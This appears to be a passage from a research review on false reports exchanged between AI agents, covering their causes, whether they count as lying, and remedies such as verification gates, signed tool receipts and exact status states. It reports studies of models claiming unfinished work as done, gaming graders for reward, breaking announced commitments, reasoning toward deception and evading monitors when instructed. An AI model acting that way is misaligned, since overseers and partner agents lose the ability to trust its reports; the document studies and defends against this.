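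A group of agents is more likely to catch a false report if its members check it independently. For example, if three agents each have a 50% chance of noticing the false report and check separately, all three miss it 12.5% of the time. If they all rely on the same summary, they may all miss it 50% of the time, the same as one agent.

### Why correlation is weak evidence

If failed runs contain twice as many false messages as successful runs, the messages may have caused the failures, but at least two other explanations are possible.

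False messages and task failure may occur together because difficult tasks cause both. An agent in a large, disorganised project is more likely to lose track of what it has done and misreport it, and also more likely to write code that doesn't work. The two would then be correlated even if no other agent read the messages.

The other possibility is that failure causes the false messages. An agent's report of "Done" is false only if the agent has failed. In OverclaimBench, for example, the overclaiming agents had already missed the defects when they wrote their reports.

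Comparing runs of similar difficulty would help with the first problem but not the second, and difficulty is hard to measure. A better approach is to change one thing and see whether the outcome changes, but the experiments covered so far have mostly changed too much at once. Turning off messages in CooperBench removed the true ones as well as the false ones, and the robot that could decline advice differed from the obedient one in more than its exposure to false claims.

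### The bomb-defusal experiment

In the 2023 study *Theory of Mind for Multi-Agent Collaboration via Large Language Models*, three agents running GPT-4 searched five connected rooms for five bombs. To defuse a bomb, they had to apply coloured wire cutters in the right order, and each agent had only two of the three colours. An agent could see only the room it was in and relied on messages for most other information.

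The agents could see only the game rules and the previous two rounds, so they soon lost track of earlier discoveries. The researchers therefore had some teams keep a written belief state. Before choosing an action, each agent in these teams updated a short text about what it knew, such as which rooms it had explored and the colour sequence of each bomb.

| | Without belief state | With belief state |
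|---|---|---|
| Invalid actions | 28.2% | 13.9% |
| Average rounds to finish | 28.3 | 12.3 |
| Score (maximum 90) | 90 | 90 |

The share of invalid actions fell by 50.7%. The teams also got through 2.3 times as much of the task per round (28.3 / 12.3), which the researchers report as a 130% gain in efficiency. They tested each version only three times, but the difference in speed is much larger than the variation between trials, so it is probably real.

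The researchers present the result as evidence that an explicit record of beliefs reduces hallucination. However, the 50.7% figure is for invalid actions, which the paper describes as ones that break the rules, such as moving to a room that isn't connected or using cutters that the agent doesn't have. The paper describes hallucination separately, as "valid but infeasible" behaviour, such as searching for a bomb that the team has already defused or stating a bomb's sequence without having inspected it. The figure therefore doesn't show whether the number of false messages fell, or by how much.

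The belief state also did several things at once:

- It preserved information from more than two rounds ago, which would save time even if every message were true.
- It repeated facts about the task close to the point where the agent chose its action. The researchers themselves suggest that this reduced invalid moves.
- It made the agent write about the situation before acting, and writing out intermediate steps often improves a language model's decisions.
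- It may have helped agents to keep track of their partners. Their accuracy on questions about what a teammate knew rose from 60.0% to 80.1%.

Any of these could have made the teams faster without changing what they told each other. The experiment also can't show that false messages make a task fail, because every GPT-4 team defused all the bombs, and hallucination at most slowed them down.

One exchange in the study shows how a false belief might still have spread. An agent, Alpha, told its team that it was moving to Room 8, which it could not reach from where it was. A teammate, Charlie, might have assumed that Alpha knew what was in Room 8. But the game showed agents where their teammates were, so Charlie could have noticed that Alpha had never arrived. A belief state would help if it prompted Charlie to compare Alpha's announcement with Alpha's actual location, but it could also do harm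 by recording the announcement as a fact.

### A test that changes one message

A cleaner experiment would pause a run just after an agent has written a false message and before anyone has read it. The researchers would copy the whole situation, including the files, the agents' memories and the conversation so far. They would then continue the run from the same point with different versions of the message:

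- **Original:** "All tests pass."
- **Silent:** the message without the claim.
- **Corrected:** "I haven't run the tests yet."

Every version starts from the same task at the same moment, so difficulty can't explain a difference in the results. Anything that had already gone wrong before the message is also the same in all three. The effect of the message is:

effect = failure rate with the original − failure rate with the corrected version

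The silent version splits this effect into two parts. If the group does worse with the original message than with silence, the false claim did harm. If it does worse with silence than with the correction, lacking the truth also hurt the group. A false "All tests pass" might do no more harm than silence if the release agent never runs tests anyway.

The researchers would also have to decide what the sender's memory should contain. If they change only the text that the release agent reads, the testing agent that sent it may still act as if it had run the tests. They could therefore correct the message, the sender's memory, both or neither. If the task succeeds only when they correct the sender's memory, the main problem was the sender's false memory of its work, which also produced the false message.

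A language model can respond differently to the same input, so each version needs many runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 50% to 40%, the researchers would need about 390 independent runs of each version. They could spread these over many false messages, but they would need more runs in total if several started from the same message, because those runs wouldn't be independent.

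If researchers pick the false messages that look most harmful, they will overestimate the average effect. They should instead draw a random sample of the messages that the event record contradicts. They should also report the effects of preemptive, never-performed and stale claims separately, since some kinds may do much more harm than others.

Researchers could also replace a true message from a run with a false one. This would measure the damage a false message could do, whereas correcting real errors measures the damage those errors actually do, which may be far less if agents tend to misreport things that don't matter.

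Researchers should track each false claim step by step after the message, recording whether the recipient mentions it, checks it, acts on it, repeats it or saves it to memory, and when somebody corrects it. If most false claims fail to spread because agents don't read them carefully, making agents more attentive could cause more task failures unless they also learn to check claims.

Simulators and software projects suit this method because researchers can copy them exactly. The method would be much harder to use in the AI Village, where the agents write to real people, whose replies researchers cannot rerun.

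## Why do models report actions that have not happened, and is it lying?

A model may report an action that has not happened because it has lost track of events, because similar conversations usually continue with such a report, because it is filling a gap between its instructions and its surroundings, or because its training rewarded reports of success. These causes can act together, but researchers have mostly tested them one at a time, often in plans or reports to users, so it is unclear how much each contributes to false messages between agents. Calling a false report a lie also requires evidence that the model represented the truth and wrote something else.

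### Losing track of what has happened

A language model has to work out what has happened from the text and images in its context window, whereas people who stand still can feel that they haven't moved. An event that didn't happen usually leaves no trace in the context window. For example, if the last entry is "Turn left", the model has to infer from the absence of any later entry that the robot hasn't turned.

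If this were the main cause, errors should become more common as the history gets longer, and a separate record of events should reduce them. Some results fit these predictions. In HalluWorld, GPT-5.5 made many more mistakes about earlier events than about things in view. The bomb-defusal teams worked faster with a written belief state, although nobody counted their false messages.

*Goal-Autopilot* (2026) describes a system for running agents unattended, designed to make silent, made-up successes impossible if three assumptions hold. The system cut the rate of fabricated success from 25.05% to 0.95%. But such a system would block a false report whatever its cause, so the result doesn't show that the agents had lost track of their work.

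Forgetting also doesn't explain why the errors would favour the agent. An agent that forgot which files it had read should sometimes report reading too few. Researchers could test this by counting how often agents wrongly report that work is unfinished, as well as how often they wrongly report that it is finished. In OverclaimBench, the evidence against a false claim was usually still in the agent's context, so the agent could have overlooked it but had not lost it.

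### Continuing the conversation in the usual way

Language models first learn to predict the next piece of text in human writing. In that writing, "Turn left at the hallway" is often followed by "OK, I've turned left", because the person turned before replying. A model that has learned this pattern may write the same reply without having turned.

If this explanation is right, false claims should appear mainly after instructions, whether or not the speaker has anything to gain. The robot-search experiment provides weak evidence for this, because preemptive claims seemed more common per exchange in the shortest conversations, where the helper tended to give commands right away. A better test would replace the instruction with a question and keep everything else the same.

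OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) suggests that models may learn some deception from deceptive text in their training data. Truthful text can also lead models to make false reports. The people who wrote "I've turned left" were mostly telling the truth, but the sentence is false when a model writes it and nobody has turned. This could also explain why OpenAI's o3 sometimes invented prior experiences, since human writing is full of true accounts of what the writer has done.

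### Filling gaps between the task and the scene

An agent may also receive a task that doesn't match its surroundings. *HEAL* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) tested this with twelve models and 2,574 prompts based on two household simulators, VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR. Each prompt contained a task and a list of the objects in the scene. The model had to turn the task into formal goals that a robot's planning software could use, such as "the soap is inside the washing machine".

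The researchers created mismatches in four ways:

- They added an object to the task description that was not in the scene, such as a printer that the robot should avoid bumping into.
- They removed an object that the task required.
- They replaced the names of objects in the scene with synonyms, such as "pail" for "bucket".
- They replaced the whole scene with an unrelated one, so that none of the required objects was present.

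For some of the models in VirtualHome, the table shows the share of objects mentioned in their goals that were not in the scene.

| Model | Original prompt | Extra object in task | Required object removed | Synonyms | Unrelated scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.0% | 2.9% | 7.6% | 22.6% | 36.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.1% | 2.2% | 16.6% | 31.0% | 14.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.5% | 12.8% | 22.8% | 8.0% | 37.6% |
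| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.2% | 3.0% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5% | 0.6% | 22.4% | 5.7% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no reasoning | 1.3% | 2.1% | 14.4% | 12.7% | 18.4% |

The synonym column overstates the problem, because a model that wrote "bucket" when the list said "pail" had understood the scene and used the wrong name. In the unrelated scenes, which are better evidence, the correct response was to produce no goals, but most models carried on as if the missing objects were there. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so about twice as often when it reasoned in writing first, so extra thinking doesn't necessarily help a model notice that a task is impossible.

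Telling the models about the mistake didn't always fix it either. When Chakraborty and colleagues named the invented objects and asked for a correction, Gemma 2 9B's hallucination rate in unrelated scenes fell only from 52.6% to 38.2%. They conclude that models don't know how to say no. Even models that invented nothing often chose an unsuitable substitute, such as turning on the shower because there was no washing machine. One model wrote that there was no cat to pick up, then gave its goal as picking up some clothes.

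A model's inventions seem to depend on which things usually go together. When the researchers removed both the soap and the washing machine from a laundry task, models tended to invent the machine but not the soap. Filling gaps may therefore be one way that models continue familiar patterns.

HEAL measured goals, not reports of past actions, and it tested models from 2024 and 2025. Applying its results to the helper's message means assuming that models fill in missing events the way they fill in missing objects. That assumption is plausible, because "go straight on to the kitchen" makes sense only if the robot has already turned, but the experiment didn't test it.

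### Training that rewards apparent success

After learning to predict text, a model usually goes through reinforcement learning. It attempts many tasks, a grader (a person, a program or another model) scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader of a coding task can't tell whether the model ran the tests, "All tests pass" may score better than "I couldn't run the tests", and the model may learn to say that tests pass whether or not they do.

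In April 2025, the research group Transluce reported that OpenAI's o3 model made false claims about its own actions. In its GPT-5 system card that August, OpenAI confirmed that o3 sometimes made such claims, reported completing tasks it hadn't completed, and invented experiences. OpenAI explained that models may learn to "trick" fallible graders, even when their internal reasoning shows uncertainty, because an attempt that looks successful earns a high reward.

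The same document compares o3 with gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5. Here "deceptive" means that a response misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions.

| Test | Deceptive responses, o3 | Deceptive responses, gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with an obstacle the model can't overcome | 47% | 17% |
| Web browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Questions about an image that is missing | 87% | 9% |

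OpenAI had trained the newer model on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting failure. The improvement suggests that rewards can change this behaviour, but not that rewards caused it. A model that answered questions about missing images out of habit might also stop if training rewarded it for noticing that the images were missing.

These tests deliberately provoke false answers. In a sample representative of real use, an OpenAI monitor that reads the models' reasoning flagged deception in about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's. On an internal set of examples, 81% of the monitor's flags were correct, and it caught 84% of the deceptive conversations. If deception was more common in those examples than in real use, a larger share of the flags in real use would have been false alarms.

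*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that rewards matter. Researchers from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research trained two copies of a model on made-up documents to give them different beliefs about their grader. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty, while the other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

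They tested snapshots of o3 from a training run without safety training. A late snapshot broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded completion, but only 9% when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%. The model's honesty therefore depended more on what it believed the grader rewarded as training continued.

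The 87% isn't an estimate of how often o3 misreports its work, because the experiment was about a broken promise and the released o3 had further training. But both copies were given the same task, so losing track of events can't explain the gap between 87% and 9%.

False reports may also depend on what the grader can see during training. Halstead and Westover discuss an OpenAI reasoning model that claimed an exhaustive search it hadn't made. Their explanation draws on a stage of training in which a reward model scores the final answer without seeing the reasoning. They also found that the model tended to answer more truthfully when they removed a comment implying that the number in question was prime, which suggests that a hint about the expected answer made a false report more likely.

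GPT-5.6 models, including Sol, were among those that often overclaimed in OverclaimBench. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the newer model received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. The flags cover much more than false reports, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from more accurate reporting.

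### Which causes fit which claims?

Compare the helper's false statement about the robot with a subagent's false statement about its own work.

| Possible cause | "Now that you have turned left" | "I reviewed all 30 files" |
|---|---|---|
| Losing track of events | Plausible, because nothing in the text marks that the robot stood still | Possible in a long task, but should also lead to reports of too little work |
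| Continuing a familiar pattern | Good fit, because directions usually continue after the previous turn | Plausible, because review reports usually describe finished reviews |
| Filling a gap | Plausible, because the next direction requires the turn | Good fit if a file is missing, weaker if every file can be opened |
| Rewards for apparent success | Poor fit, because the helper gains nothing | Good fit, because a grader may reward the claim without checking it |

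The helper has no obvious reason to mislead the robot, since they share a goal and a false claim about the robot's position makes that goal harder to reach. GPT-4-turbo also predates OpenAI's reasoning models, so the training that OpenAI blames for some of o3's behaviour is less likely to explain the helper's false claims. Rewards could still have had an indirect effect. If people who rated earlier answers preferred confident, helpful-sounding ones, the model may have learned to write as if the task was going well, even when doing so was no help.

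Rewards are a better explanation for the subagent's claim, but probably not the only one. A model that has opened 24 of 30 files may have a vague record of what it read, a familiar format for reports and a learned preference for sounding as if it has finished. Each of these would make the same claim more likely.

To separate these causes, researchers could ask an agent about its own work and its partner's in otherwise identical situations. If rewards for apparent success are the main cause, the agent should make false claims more often about its own work. If the agent is continuing a familiar pattern, the rates of false claims about its own work and its partner's should be closer.

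### What would make a false report a lie?

A robot that wrongly infers from a blurred image that it has entered the kitchen makes an error when it reports "I'm in the kitchen." The same message is a lie if the robot represents its location as the hallway and writes "kitchen" to mislead its partner. Philosophers disagree about whether every lie needs an intention to deceive, but a speaker who is unaware that a statement is false is not usually lying.

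Researchers distinguish lying from error in different ways. In its work on lie detection, Anthropic defines a lie as a statement that the model believes to be false. *DecepEval* defines deception as goal-directed behaviour that misrepresents the situation, and requires a mismatch with either the information the agent has or the real state of its environment. A mistaken agent can also misrepresent the real state of its environment, so this definition has to rely on the goal to separate deception from error. Smyth and colleagues avoid the question by defining an overclaim without reference to intent.

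Some labels for false reports imply an intent to deceive that the evidence doesn't establish. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) classifies an agent's claim to have taken an action as "deception" if there is no evidence that the agent took it. This test would also include an agent that had lost track of its work. In another category, the same paper describes an agent that "hallucinated a false Git commit history to deflect blame", which combines a word for error with a motive.

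### Announcing one action and taking another

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, tried to record models' intentions by having the models write them down. Five agents played a ten-round game. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, announced to the group what it would do, read all the announcements, and then chose its action in private. The researchers could then compare each agent's plan, announcement and action.

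In one of the six games, the agents split a restaurant bill and each chooses a cheap or an expensive meal. Everyone does better if all choose the cheap meal, but each agent gains by ordering the expensive one because the others help pay for it. Shi and colleagues call it premeditated deception when an agent privately plans to order the expensive meal, announces the cheap one, and then orders the expensive one. They call it an impulsive deviation when an agent plans and announces the cheap meal but then orders the expensive one.

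When all five agents ran on the same model, the rate of broken announcements depended heavily on the game:

| Model | Lowest rate in any game | Highest rate in any game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3% | 96.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 61.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.2% | 98.6% |

In the games where models broke the most announcements, they had already described over 90% of those breaks in their private plans. But when GPT-5.2 played a game in which somebody has to volunteer to take a loss for the group, it had planned only 4.5% of its breaks in advance.

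The results show that models can write one plan and announce another, but the set-up encouraged this. Shi and colleagues instructed agents to maximise their own outcome. The planning prompt then had separate questions about what the agents would do and what they would say in public, which suggested that the answers could differ. Agents also saw their private plan again before their final choice, which probably made them more likely to follow it. The researchers warn that the written plan may not reflect the process that produced the action, and that their rates don't estimate deception in real use.

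Some broken announcements also look strange as lies. In the restaurant game, Llama agents broke 98.4% of their announcements by announcing the expensive meal and ordering the cheap one. This left the group better off than if everyone had ordered the expensive meal. In the same game, Claude agents broke every announcement in the first round but only 6% in the second, after seeing the results.

Llama also seemed to treat announcements as commitments, while GPT-5.2 and Claude seemed to treat them as cheap talk, meaning messages that carry no penalty and bind nobody. A single Llama agent that announced first among four Claude agents earned an average of 0.02 points per round, while the Claude agents earned 2.62. If all the players understood that announcements were not binding, a false one would be more like a bluff in poker than a false report to a colleague. But Llama apparently didn't treat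 them that way, and it scored poorly as a result.

These announcements concern future actions, so breaking one is not a message hallucination. But "I intend to order the cheap meal" describes the agent's present intention, which the private plan may contradict. A false report of a past action is false as soon as the agent sends it, even if the agent later does what it reported.

Studies that compare agents' plans with their actions have a similar limitation. SPADE-Bench, by Bu and colleagues (2026), compares an agent's declared plan with the tool calls it then makes. Smyth and colleagues note that the benchmark puts agents under deliberate pressure and simulates the tools. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) uses a program to check whether agents carry out their planned steps in order on household, web and programming tasks. But a good agent may abandon a plan because a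 file is missing or it finds a better method, so a departure from the plan is weak evidence of deception unless the agent conceals it or reports that it followed the plan.

### What can written reasoning show?

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. A researcher who reads this reasoning, often called a trace, may learn more about a false report than the message alone can show. Suppose an agent that has not run any tests tells its partner, "All tests pass." Its trace might contain any of these:

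- "I haven't run the tests, but I'll report that they pass." The truth was available to the model when it wrote the message, so this is strong evidence of dishonesty.
- "The tests have passed, so I'll report that." The error was already present in the reasoning, which makes an honest mistake more likely.
- Nothing about the tests. This leaves the question open.

Some false reports are difficult to describe as losing track of the facts, because the model's reasoning trace explicitly justifies the deception. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* describes a test in which GPT-5 could report a false value in pursuit of a goal. It did so in 3% of runs, and in 21% when the instructions strongly emphasised the goal. In the latter runs, the deception typically followed explicit reasoning that the goal should take priority. In 18% of runs with the strong goal, the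 model also maintained the false value when audited.

A reasoning trace that doesn't mention deception is weaker evidence of honesty. Anthropic measured how often the written reasoning of an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed what had influenced its answer. Training raised the rate at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. A model can therefore leave out something that affected its answer, including what it expects a grader to reward. In the o3 experiments, Højmark and colleagues found that models reasoned about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%.

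Reasoning traces may also become less informative as models improve. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra can control its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. In tests that instructed Astra to evade OpenAI's monitors, the monitors could miss misbehaviour. OpenAI also judged Astra better behaved overall, so fewer admissions in the trace could reflect better behaviour, better concealment or both.

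Another approach is to ask the model afterwards whether its answer was wrong. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* gives results from five tests of hallucination on a version of GPT-5 that OpenAI trained to confess. The model hallucinated and admitted it in 39.2% of cases, and hallucinated without admitting it in 2.9%, so it admitted about 93% of its hallucinations. In another 11% of cases it confessed although it hadn't hallucinated, which is about a fifth of the cases without a hallucination. A confession may mean that the model knew the answer was false when it gave it, that it noticed the mistake when asked, or that it had learned to confess when unsure.

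*Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (Wu et al., 2026) compared 16 models' answers to related questions, instead of relying on the models' own accounts, to estimate the mismatch between what they believed and what they wrote. For most models, the mismatch grew as the questions became harder. The researchers interpret this as a sign of deception, but confusion could also produce inconsistent answers to hard questions. Højmark and colleagues' results are harder to explain as confusion, because the model's beliefs about what the grader and OpenAI's leadership wanted changed while the task stayed the same.

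### Hallucination or dishonesty?

"Hallucination" is a good general term for these outputs because it doesn't depend on what a model believes. It also fits the helper's claim about the left turn, which could have come from a habit of continuing familiar conversations. The grid tests in the robot experiment suggest that the helper often didn't know where the robot was, so there is little reason to call the claim a lie.

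Calling every false report a hallucination can make it sound like a random slip. If a model reports success more often when it thinks the grader rewards success, or writes that it hasn't done the work and then claims that it has, calling it "dishonest" helps readers predict how it will behave elsewhere. For example, it may report accurately when somebody is likely to check and misreport otherwise. This prediction doesn't depend on whether the model is conscious or has beliefs in the human sense.

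It therefore makes sense to call all of these outputs message hallucinations. Some can also be called dishonest when there is evidence about what the model represented or what its behaviour responded to. Most overclaims in agents' reports fall between the helper's mistake and the explicit deception in Apollo's test. In these cases, the truth was in the agent's context and training may have favoured the false claim, but a log of the agent's actions can't show whether it took the truth into account when it wrote the report.

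## What reduces false reports between agents?

Some remedies work whether a false report is a lie or an honest mistake. One is an independent check, in which a program holds back an agent's "done" message until it detects the finished work. Other remedies change what agents put in their messages or train agents to report more accurately. The independent check has the strongest evidence, but it works only for claims that a program can test.

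Giving the sender better information may help too. Dorbala and colleagues told the helper that the robot couldn't move during a conversation, and some bomb-defusal teams kept a written belief state. Neither study counted false messages with and without the change.

### Checking the work before accepting "done"

Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski (2026), in *When the Consumer Is an Agent*, tested an independent check on a live data service with several storage sites. Agents running on seven models had to copy a file to a named site, or delete a file from every site, and confirm the result. Changes take time to spread between sites, so the service may accept a request well before the file arrives.

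Before each task, the researchers set a deadline of 30 seconds and a condition that a program could test, such as whether the target site held the expected number of bytes. A separate program then checked the service every three seconds, and the agents couldn't see its results. Its verdict was "fulfilled" if it detected that the condition was met in time, "violated" if it could read the service but didn't detect that the condition was met, and "not determined" if it couldn't read enough to decide.

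In 56 copying trials, the service worked normally and nothing stopped the agents' reports. The file arrived on time in 33 trials and not in the other 23. Agents reported success in 21 of those 23, and in all but one of the 21 they had looked at some evidence first:

- In six, the agent saw nothing at the target site and reported success anyway.
- In five, it treated the successful submission of the transfer job as proof of arrival.
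- In five, the file did arrive, but after the deadline. (A separate count in the paper gives four.)
- In four, it read the total size of the surrounding folder and took it for the size of the file.

For most of these claims, the file never arrived while the researchers were watching, usually because the agent hadn't started a transfer or had directed it to the wrong target, so the claims were not just premature. Telling agents to check before they report would not have been enough, since nearly all of them did check.

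The researchers also compared several grounds for accepting a report.

| Grounds for accepting "done" | Failed copies accepted (of 23) | Successful copies not accepted (of 33) | Failed deletions accepted (of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own report | 21 | 9 | 12 |
| No errors or alarms from the service | 14 | 1 | 11 |
| An LLM judge that reads the transcript | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| One look at the service when the agent reports | 1 | 0 | 9 |

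The judge let no failures through, but it also accepted none of the 40 successful deletions, so it was useless for that task. Checking once worked almost perfectly for copies but poorly for deletions, so a partner that checks only once, when the message arrives, may still accept a false report.

In new trials, the program acted as a gate and released a completion report only after a "fulfilled" verdict. If the agent had made a mistake, the system called it again with the correct target. If the service was slow, the system waited. Half of the 112 gated copying trials had an artificial delay that made every first attempt miss the deadline. The gate accepted 109 completions and marked the other three trials as unverified. Later observations contradicted none of these 109 completions and none of the 50 in the gated deletion trials.

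That clean record is partly a result of the test's design, because the later observations checked the same condition as the gate. A file of the right length with the wrong contents would have passed both. The agents' first attempts were also no better with the gate. Without the artificial delay, the first attempt failed in 29 of 56 gated trials, compared with 23 of 56 ungated ones. The gate blocked false reports and gave the agents another chance. It raised running costs by 5–17% for the two models with separate billing.

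Orzechowski and colleagues also tried giving agents the exact target, the condition and the deadline, without a gate. Failures fell from 23 to 8 in 56 trials, and false reports fell from 23 to 6. Better instructions reduced false reports mainly by reducing failures. Agents that did fail still usually claimed success.

These agents reported to users, but a gate could work the same way between two agents. The release agent in the earlier example would receive "All tests pass" only after a program had found a passing test run for the current version of the software.

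The effect may be smaller when the task has no condition as simple as a byte count. *Coati* (Ying, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a phone agent that checks its own claims of completion against a record of what appeared on the screen. This check cut false claims by about a third, while the task success rate stayed similar. In one spreadsheet task in *StructAgent* (2026), an auditor rejected the agent's report of "done" when 8 of the 21 required cells were filled, and accepted it once all 21 were.

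Someone other than the agent should set the acceptance tests for its work. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) examined 35 reports by agents that had to devise their own tests. In every report, the agent certified that it had verified each requirement. In three cases, the agent had noticed a discrepancy and blamed it on something outside its own work, and the official grader then failed it on that item.

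### Checks need a way to repair the work

A system that rejects every report would never pass on a false one, so it also matters how much work gets finished. Huang and colleagues tested simple software systems, varying checking and recovery separately. One system updated business records, one passed files between two programs, and one published maps. Each went through 12 types of scenario, and the table shows how many types ended in a false success.

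| System | Basic version | Checks only | Ordering and recovery only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business records | 8 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Shared files | 5 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Maps | 8 | 1 | 10 | 1 |

With checks alone, the map system had one type of false success, but it published a correct map in only one of the 12 types. With both mechanisms, it published a correct map in eight types and stopped safely in three.

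The experiment consisted of 2,160 runs, but the ten variants of each scenario always gave the same result, so there were at most 216 distinct outcomes. The researchers also built the scenarios around the faults that their mechanisms address. The results show how the mechanisms interact, but don't predict how often the mechanisms would help in practice.

Even when nothing went wrong, the extra safety raised the number of operations from two to five for business records, from six to twelve for shared files, and from one to three for maps.

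### Replacing "done" with exact states

The message "The port is updated" could mean that an agent has requested the change, saved it in a file, sent the file to the server, or seen the server use the new port. A recipient may assume the server is using the new port when the sender has only requested the change. Separate status messages for each stage would remove the ambiguity.

Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, devised such a scheme for withdrawing an agent's permission to use tools. The agent reaches its tools through eight gateways, each with its own copy of the permission. Cancelling the permission takes six stages.

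| Stage | What has happened | Possible status message |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer has recorded the cancellation | Requested |
| C1 | The cancellation is in a queue | Waiting to be sent |
| C2 | A receiving server has acknowledged it | Sent and acknowledged |
| C3 | That server has verified and stored it | Received |
| C4 | Every gateway has applied it and returned a receipt | In effect |
| C5 | No forbidden action got through during a set period | Effect confirmed |

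In the main experiment, two receiving servers each passed cancellations on to four gateways. The researchers blocked only the connection from the second server to its gateways. That server had stored the cancellation, so "received" was true. Of the 225 calls in total, 112 came to its gateways, which still let them all through, and each one changed a file or a database. This happened in all 30 repetitions, and in 30 more on a second set of machines. When the connection worked, no calls got through.

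The share of calls that got through, 49.8%, follows from the researchers' decision to send 112 of the 225 calls through the blocked server's gateways, so it doesn't estimate how often cancellations fail. The experiment shows what happens if a message stops at that point.

Up to stage C3, the records look identical whether or not the gateways have applied the cancellation, so no rule that uses only those records can be right in both cases. The researchers applied three rules to eight test cases, only one of which was complete. Treating "received" as complete wrongly accepted seven cases, and treating "in effect" as complete wrongly accepted five. Requiring all the evidence through C5 accepted only the complete case. These cases were designed to test the distinctions, so the numbers aren't error rates for real systems.

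In another test, an agent running GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, carried on with file and database tasks after a cancellation. When the cancellation was in effect at the gateways, the gateways refused all 31 of the agent's later calls. When it had reached only the receiving servers, 344 later calls got through and made 145 changes.

None of the software in this experiment sent a false status. An agent would introduce an error if it summarised "received" as "revoked". Exact states make that mistake harder to make and easier to spot, but they don't stop an agent from choosing the wrong state. An agent that writes "The file is updated" without opening the file could just as easily write "in effect", unless a program fills in the status from the event record.

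The extra bookkeeping takes little time on a small scale. With eight gateways, nearly all completion checks took less than 1.5 milliseconds. Storing receipts from 1,024 gateways took almost four seconds, which could be too slow when permission has to end immediately. The final verdict covers only the gateways on the list, so a gateway left off it could still accept calls.

### Attaching evidence that a partner can check

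A sender can also attach evidence to its claim. Khatua and colleagues suggest that coding agents paste function signatures (a function's name and inputs), state exactly where they will insert code, and test the combined code before declaring it safe. Some successful pairs in CooperBench made similarly specific commitments without prompting, but the researchers didn't test the effect of requiring them from every pair.

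A pasted diff, which lists the lines an agent has changed, would let a partner notice a mismatch like the wrong default in the Jinja case. But a language model can write a plausible diff for an edit it never made, so to confirm that the change exists, the partner needs evidence the sender couldn't have invented.

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes one way to check a model's claims about its tool use. The software that runs tools for the model writes a receipt with the tool's name, the time, and digital fingerprints of the input and output, and signs it with a secret key that the model can't access. If the model claims to have searched a mailbox and found five messages, a program can check the receipts and find that the search returned three, or that no search took place.

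Basu tested the method on 1,200 responses with deliberately inserted errors and 600 correct ones. He reports that it detected 91% of the errors, gave false alarms on 4% of the correct responses, and added about 12 milliseconds per response. The overall detection rate may be a little lower, because the six types of error were equally common and their separate rates average 87%. The method detected invented tool calls most often (94.2%) and invented sources least often (78.4%). Real errors may also be subtler than inserted ones.

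The responses went to users. Agents would need one more safeguard to exchange such receipts, because with the type of signature Basu uses, anyone who can check a receipt has the key needed to forge one. The surrounding software should therefore keep the key and do the checking. If the agents belong to different organisations, a public-key signature would be better, because it lets a recipient check a receipt without being able to create one.

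An agent could also attach a genuine receipt to the wrong claim. *Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tied each claim to the exact passage that supports it, the version of the source, and the actions that led to the claim. Its checker caught 1,275 of 1,280 attempts to swap one of these parts. It caught 99.2% of the attempts that moved a receipt to a different claim, compared with 18% for a citation plus a separate log of actions.

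A valid receipt doesn't show that the evidence supports the claim. Hu and colleagues wrote 16 misleading claims that shared enough words with their sources to pass a simple word-matching test, and all 16 did. A stricter test accepted 7.3% of unsupported claims in a separate set. In a real example from Yang and colleagues' sample, the health check had tested an outdated version of the software. A receipt that records the version would make the mismatch easier to notice, but somebody would still have to compare it with the version in the claim.

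The best evidence that checkable messages help a whole team comes from Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AECP*. They replaced free-text messages between coding agents with two kinds of structured record:

- A finding states a fact about the code and which part of the code it concerns, and may include a test. The surrounding software runs the test before sharing the finding and rejects it if the test fails. It marks findings without a test as unchecked.
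- A contract states what a piece of code will look like from outside, such as its function names and inputs. The software compares the finished code with the contract. If the contract changes, agents that rely on it can't finish until they have read the new version.

Teams of three passed about 52% of the hidden tests with these records and about 41% with free-text messages. A single agent passed 47%, so teams using free-text messages again did worse than one agent. Teams using the records finished 16.5% faster than the free-text teams but used 46% more tokens than the single agent.

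The main results don't include a count of false claims, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from blocking them. The software also showed each finding to agents when they opened the relevant code, which would help even if every message were true. The rule about changed contracts addresses stale claims directly. But the automatic comparison covers only the code's form, so a function with the right name and inputs could still return wrong answers.

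### Passing on warnings with the message

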